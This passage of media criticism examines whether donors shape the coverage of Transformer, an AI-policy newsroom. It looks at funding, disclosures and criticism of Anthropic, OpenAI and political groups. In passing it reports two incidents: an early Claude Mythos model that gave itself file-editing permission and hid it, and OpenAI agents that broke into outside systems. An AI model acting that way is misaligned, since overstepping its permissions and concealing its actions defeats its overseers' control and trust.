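Like AI safety donors, AI companies have a stake in AI policy and give money to journalism. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calculated in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that OpenAI had given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. He said this was many times what Microsoft and Google had given, and that Anthropic had not yet joined in. Some of OpenAI's money went through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, both of which Tofel disclosed as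 occasional clients.

In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million to Lenfest's AI fellowships, half in cash and half in credit for its products (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*).

The $25 million is close to the $23.1 million that Manifund records from Coefficient Giving to Tarbell since 2022, but the two sums pay for different things. Tofel saw OpenAI's money largely as payment for newsrooms to adopt AI faster. Tarbell funds journalism about AI, so its choices more directly affect what people read about it. OpenAI has the clearer conflict of interest, because newsrooms have to report on the company that is paying them. Tofel suspected that OpenAI also hoped to reduce any appetite for regulation. OpenAI is therefore poorly placed to object to newsrooms taking money from funders with a stake in their coverage, though its narrower complaint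 about NBC's missing disclosure was fair.

Tofel, who did not discuss Tarbell, was much less worried about individual philanthropy from AI fortunes than about corporate gifts, because he expected many donors with varying motives. His reasoning offers little reassurance about Transformer, since one foundation supplies nearly nine-tenths of Tarbell's recorded income.

He also advised newsrooms that build tools with an AI company's money to name the company, not just the intermediary that passed the money on. By that standard, a line at the end of an article crediting a grant from Tarbell is incomplete, because most readers won't know who funds Tarbell. Transformer does better by naming Coefficient Giving on its own site.

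Tofel believes editors can stay independent of their funders and has seen them do so many times. But he warned that larger gifts bring a greater temptation not to offend the funder, and few newsrooms depend on one funder as heavily as Transformer does.

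## What Transformer's published work shows about its independence

Readers can use Transformer's articles to check whether donors steer its coverage. If they do, its writers would probably go easy on Coefficient Giving, effective altruism and Anthropic, and leave out awkward disclosures. If the editorial firewall works, the writers should criticise all three when the facts call for it and disclose the connections. The articles are less useful for judging the selection effect, because an editor whom donors backed for his sincere views would also write freely while sharing their basic outlook.

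How much a critical article shows about Transformer's independence depends on what it criticizes. Donors who worry about AI may be pleased to read that a company is doing too little about safety, but they would have more reason to dislike an article arguing that the danger is exaggerated.

### Criticism of Anthropic

In January 2026, Hashim criticized Anthropic's approach to regulation in a Transformer article, *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had just written a 20,000-word essay about the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, including bioterrorism and systems beyond human control. Hashim thought Amodei described the dangers well but wrote that Amodei's proposals "read like they were written for a different world".

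Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, and to write stricter rules once those laws had produced evidence. Hashim objected that this would take too long. California passed SB 53 almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT, yet Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. Hashim called the plan "negligently risky" and accused Anthropic of watering down past bills and of taking investment from undemocratic countries while warning about their power.

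He quoted no reply from Anthropic, which is normal enough in a commentary on an essay. He did give Amodei's reasons for going slowly, such as the fear that overly prescriptive laws would become "safety theater". But the accusation about bills went beyond the essay, and Anthropic might have wanted to answer it.

The article is hard to reconcile with Dossier's theory that this kind of journalism helps Anthropic get rules that keep out competitors. Hashim complained that Anthropic asked for too little regulation, and warned that Amodei was making himself easy to dismiss as a chief executive "crying wolf to shape regulation in his favor". This is good evidence that Transformer doesn't protect Anthropic. But a donor who wants strict AI laws could have agreed with the whole article, so it is weak evidence that Transformer would contradict its funders.

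The same is true of most of Transformer's other unflattering coverage of Anthropic. In April Transformer published an article by Ford about an early version of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, which gave itself permission to edit a file and then disguised what it had done. Ford's evidence came from Anthropic's researchers. She noted that Anthropic called Mythos its "best-aligned model" but also admitted that it probably posed a greater alignment risk than any model the company had released before. In October Transformer published a piece by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

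*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quoted the MisAnthropic Statement, whose signatories say that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while weakening its safety pledges. It also quoted, without comment, one of the signatories, Dan Hendrycks, who said that numerous AI safety groups agreed in private but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". Critics make much the same accusation about journalism paid for by safety donors.

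Transformer has been at least as hard on OpenAI as on Anthropic. On its front page in March 2026, it called the limits in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon "a mirage" and OpenAI's account of them "misleading at best". It also ran a long profile of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that portrayed him as a political street fighter. OpenAI may have given reporters more to criticise. To show that Transformer favours Anthropic, somebody would have to compare how it covered similar conduct by the two companies, and nobody seems to have done so.

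### Disagreements with allies

Ford's March article, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, covered a subject that a publication wanting to protect effective altruism would have avoided. According to the summary under its headline, the money could "flood EA-aligned nonprofits with cash", and whether that is good "depends on who you ask". Ford was inviting questions about money that might one day reach her employer.

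In an April 2026 Transformer article, *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim openly criticised political allies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a ban on building data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity bills. Sanders had talked about the risk of human extinction when he announced the bill, so AI safety advocates had some reason to welcome it.

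Hashim thought it was badly written. He pointed out that it never defined "safe" or "effective" and had no plan for reaching an international treaty, without which development might move to countries with weaker rules. He also thought that people worried about catastrophe were "a very junior partner" in a coalition with environmental and labour groups, and would lose whenever their aims conflicted. But he conceded that populism might be the only way to get concerns about catastrophe heard.

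Hashim quoted no response to these criticisms from Sanders or Ocasio-Cortez, though he mentioned an earlier complaint by Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir that established safety groups were too cosy with AI development. A reader objected in the comments that Hashim had treated an opportunity as a problem, because people who want cheap energy and secure jobs could also support action on extinction risk if safety advocates earned their trust. The reader disagreed with Hashim about strategy but did not dispute his facts.

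By November Hashim was criticising some people in AI safety for the opposite fault. They expected AI to begin training its own successors within months and had given up on legislation. He called this defeatist and premature.

In both articles Hashim accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe and argued about what to do. Transformer has occasionally published sharper criticism of the movement itself. In October it quoted Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who said too much of the AI safety community was "a giant homogenous blob of correlated views" whose members made the same mistakes. But that was a short quotation in a roundup, and Transformer's writers did not examine whether he was right.

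### Reporting on industry-backed groups

Transformer's investigations of groups on the other side are mostly about money. In January Hashim wrote about American Resolve, a technology nonprofit set up by the political consultancy Targeted Victory. According to Transformer, the nonprofit sent most of its money to the consultancy and appeared to be a channel for funding it. In March Irwin reported that Build American AI, which claimed more than 500,000 supporters, had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit supporters.

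Findings like these don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI risk, and the groups could use their accounts to refute them. The donors' views may still have influenced the choice of target.

Transformer has regularly covered Leading the Future. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described several setbacks for the committee by mid-October 2026. It had reported no new donations for the previous quarter. An adviser to Ron Conway, one of its major donors, said that Conway regretted giving it money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests by OpenAI staff, which Transformer's own reporting had reportedly helped to provoke. Much of this information came from official filings or other news organisations, so readers could check it.

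But Hashim, who wrote the analysis, quoted no reply from Leading the Future. He accused it of trying to buy AI policy with "obscene amounts of money", but wrote that AI safety money would "spring into action" to oppose it. In autumn 2025, he had used the same warm tone in Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, which introduced Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, two of the candidates this money supported, as "AI safety champions".

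His figures also supported his conclusion less than he suggested. He described a safety coalition willing to outspend Leading the Future, but the safety spending he listed totals $8.2 million, while Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million since its launch. He may have been right about the trend, because some of the safety figures covered only the latest instalments and Leading the Future's disclosed spending over the previous month was $4.65 million. He did not give the safety groups' total spending, which would settle the question.

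Transformer does scrutinise those groups, though. Its campaign finance tracker includes safety committees, and Hashim linked to its page on one of them, Guardrails Alliance. He also told readers that Anthropic backed another, Public First. In March, Irwin reported rival polls in the New York race that Bores eventually lost, one from Public First that had him ahead and one from Leading the Future that did not. She wrote in the headline that both sides claimed the lead.

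### Five weekly editions

The weekly briefing opens with a short analysis of one subject, and Transformer's opinions are usually clearest there. The briefing comes out on Fridays, and the staff took 27 November off, so there should have been 12 editions from September to November 2026. The table below covers five of them, including the September edition on President Trump.

Two of the five are mainly about Congress. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) complained that members were doing little after OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems. She asked people in Congress what they planned, and took their replies to mean they planned nothing. In October, Hashim and Irwin's (2026) *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* went through the bills Democrats were proposing in case they won control of Congress.

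| Edition | Subject of the lead | Whom it criticises | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin, 4 September | Inaction in Congress | Congress | No particular bill |
| Hashim and colleagues, 18 September | Trump's rejection of an AI slowdown | Trump | Slower AI development |
| Hashim and Irwin, 9 October | Democrats' AI bills | Nobody at length, though it calls a proposed ban on superintelligence "radical" | No particular bill |
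| Hashim and Irwin, 16 October | Leading the Future's troubles | Leading the Future, Brockman and Lehane | AI regulation in general |
| Hashim and colleagues, 20 November | Whether policy can still prevent disaster | Safety advocates who have given up, and the Trump administration | State action, including California's proposed emergency shutdown powers |

All five leads assume that governments should do more about AI, and none criticises Anthropic or a known funder of Tarbell. They differ slightly on what governments should do. The authors were unenthusiastic about a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but in November Hashim saw growing support in Congress for a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, as a reason for optimism.

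Earlier editions fit the same pattern. In June, *The best AI bill yet may not get far* leaned towards supporting a federal bill that House Democrats were expected to oppose, because waiting for a better one would lose time. In July, *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, followed by an agreement between America and China. Hashim, who wrote both, is free to disagree with either party, but he consistently wants more government control over powerful AI.

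Five editions are too few to show how often Transformer criticises anybody. If two of the 12 leads had attacked Anthropic, five chosen at random would miss both about a third of the time. These five were not chosen at random, and they lean towards Congress and the midterm elections. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026), published the week before the period began, led with jobs and public hostility to AI, which suggests that a fuller count would include more subjects. The count also can't show why the editors chose a subject, because an independent newsroom that believed what Hashim believes could have published every one of these leads.

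### Few challenges to the case for AI risk

The opinion section is the natural place to argue that fears of AI catastrophe are mistaken. Five articles from its first six months give some idea of its range. In September 2025, three authors wrote that time was running out to make open-weight models (those anyone can download and modify) safe. In December, Scott Singer warned that China's plan to spread AI through its economy could cause unrest. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican, made a moral argument about superintelligence. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called for a more nuanced approach to autonomous weapons, and Lord Hunt, a member of the British House of Lords, called for a moratorium on superintelligence research.

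The writers come from different professions and countries, so Transformer can fairly call them diverse. But judging by the headlines and summaries, none argues that the risk of catastrophe is small or that regulation would do more harm than good, so the section includes little from the accelerationist side.

Some of Transformer's features question particular claims about AI risk, which is useful, but they don't challenge the wider case. In February 2026 Ford asked how worried people should be about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons. According to the summary of her article, it is hard to identify what stops such attacks now, and harder still to know whether AI is making them easier. In September Felix Simon examined whether persuasive AI could have much influence outside experiments, under a headline telling readers not to panic yet.

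Sceptics of the wider case appear mostly in the weekly roundup of quotations, where the editors don't always treat them evenhandedly. The January edition with the Amodei article quoted Jeffrey Ding, who said that human-level AI had been "two years away" since he began studying the subject in 2017. It introduced Ed Zitron, a well-known critic of the AI industry, with the words "Ed Zitron continues to Ed Zitron", and followed his doubts about AI's usefulness with a rebuttal from someone who it said had "pointed out the obvious". In September the roundup quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya dismissing the alarm over OpenAI's agents as "another Covid hoax".

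One would expect this imbalance if donors had chosen an editor who shared their concerns, but it could have other causes. Transformer tells readers that it takes transformative AI seriously, and its editors may see no point in debating that repeatedly. Accelerationists may also prefer to write for larger or friendlier publications. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which articles Transformer has commissioned or turned down.

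### Disclosures and disputed facts

Transformer has disclosed its funding inside an article at least once. In September 2025, Hashim disclosed in *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do* that Transformer's publisher, Tarbell, received money from the Future of Life Institute. The ethics guide leaves unclear whether the promise to disclose covers Tarbell's smaller donors, but Hashim acted in this case as if it did.

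The lead articles on Amodei and AI populism contain no funding disclosure, nor do those of 4 September, 9 October, 16 October and 20 November 2026. Transformer's rule did not require one, because none of these articles is about a known funder of Tarbell.

Hashim has also been open about some of his contact with the people he covers. In Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*, from autumn 2025, he told readers he had just spent a weekend at a conference with many of the people developing the most advanced AI. Mixing with people in the industry did not stop him from publishing his attack on Amodei, one of its leaders, a few months later.

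He and his colleagues can be quick to doubt other people's assurances. When OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, in spring 2026, Transformer wrote that the deal raised questions about the show's promised editorial independence, because its staff would report to Lehane and help with OpenAI's marketing. Transformer's staff have no such marketing role, and Tarbell is not an AI company, but Transformer also asks readers to trust a promise of independence from its owner.

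Public challenges to Transformer's facts seem to be rare. In the clearest one, Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, denied that his committee had ever received money from OpenAI. Transformer's October article does not contradict him, since Hashim attributed the donations to Brockman and other investors, not to the company. Hashim also wrote that Brockman and Lehane, both senior OpenAI executives, had helped to found the committee. The remaining disagreement therefore seems to be less about who donated than about whether OpenAI can distance itself from the committee.
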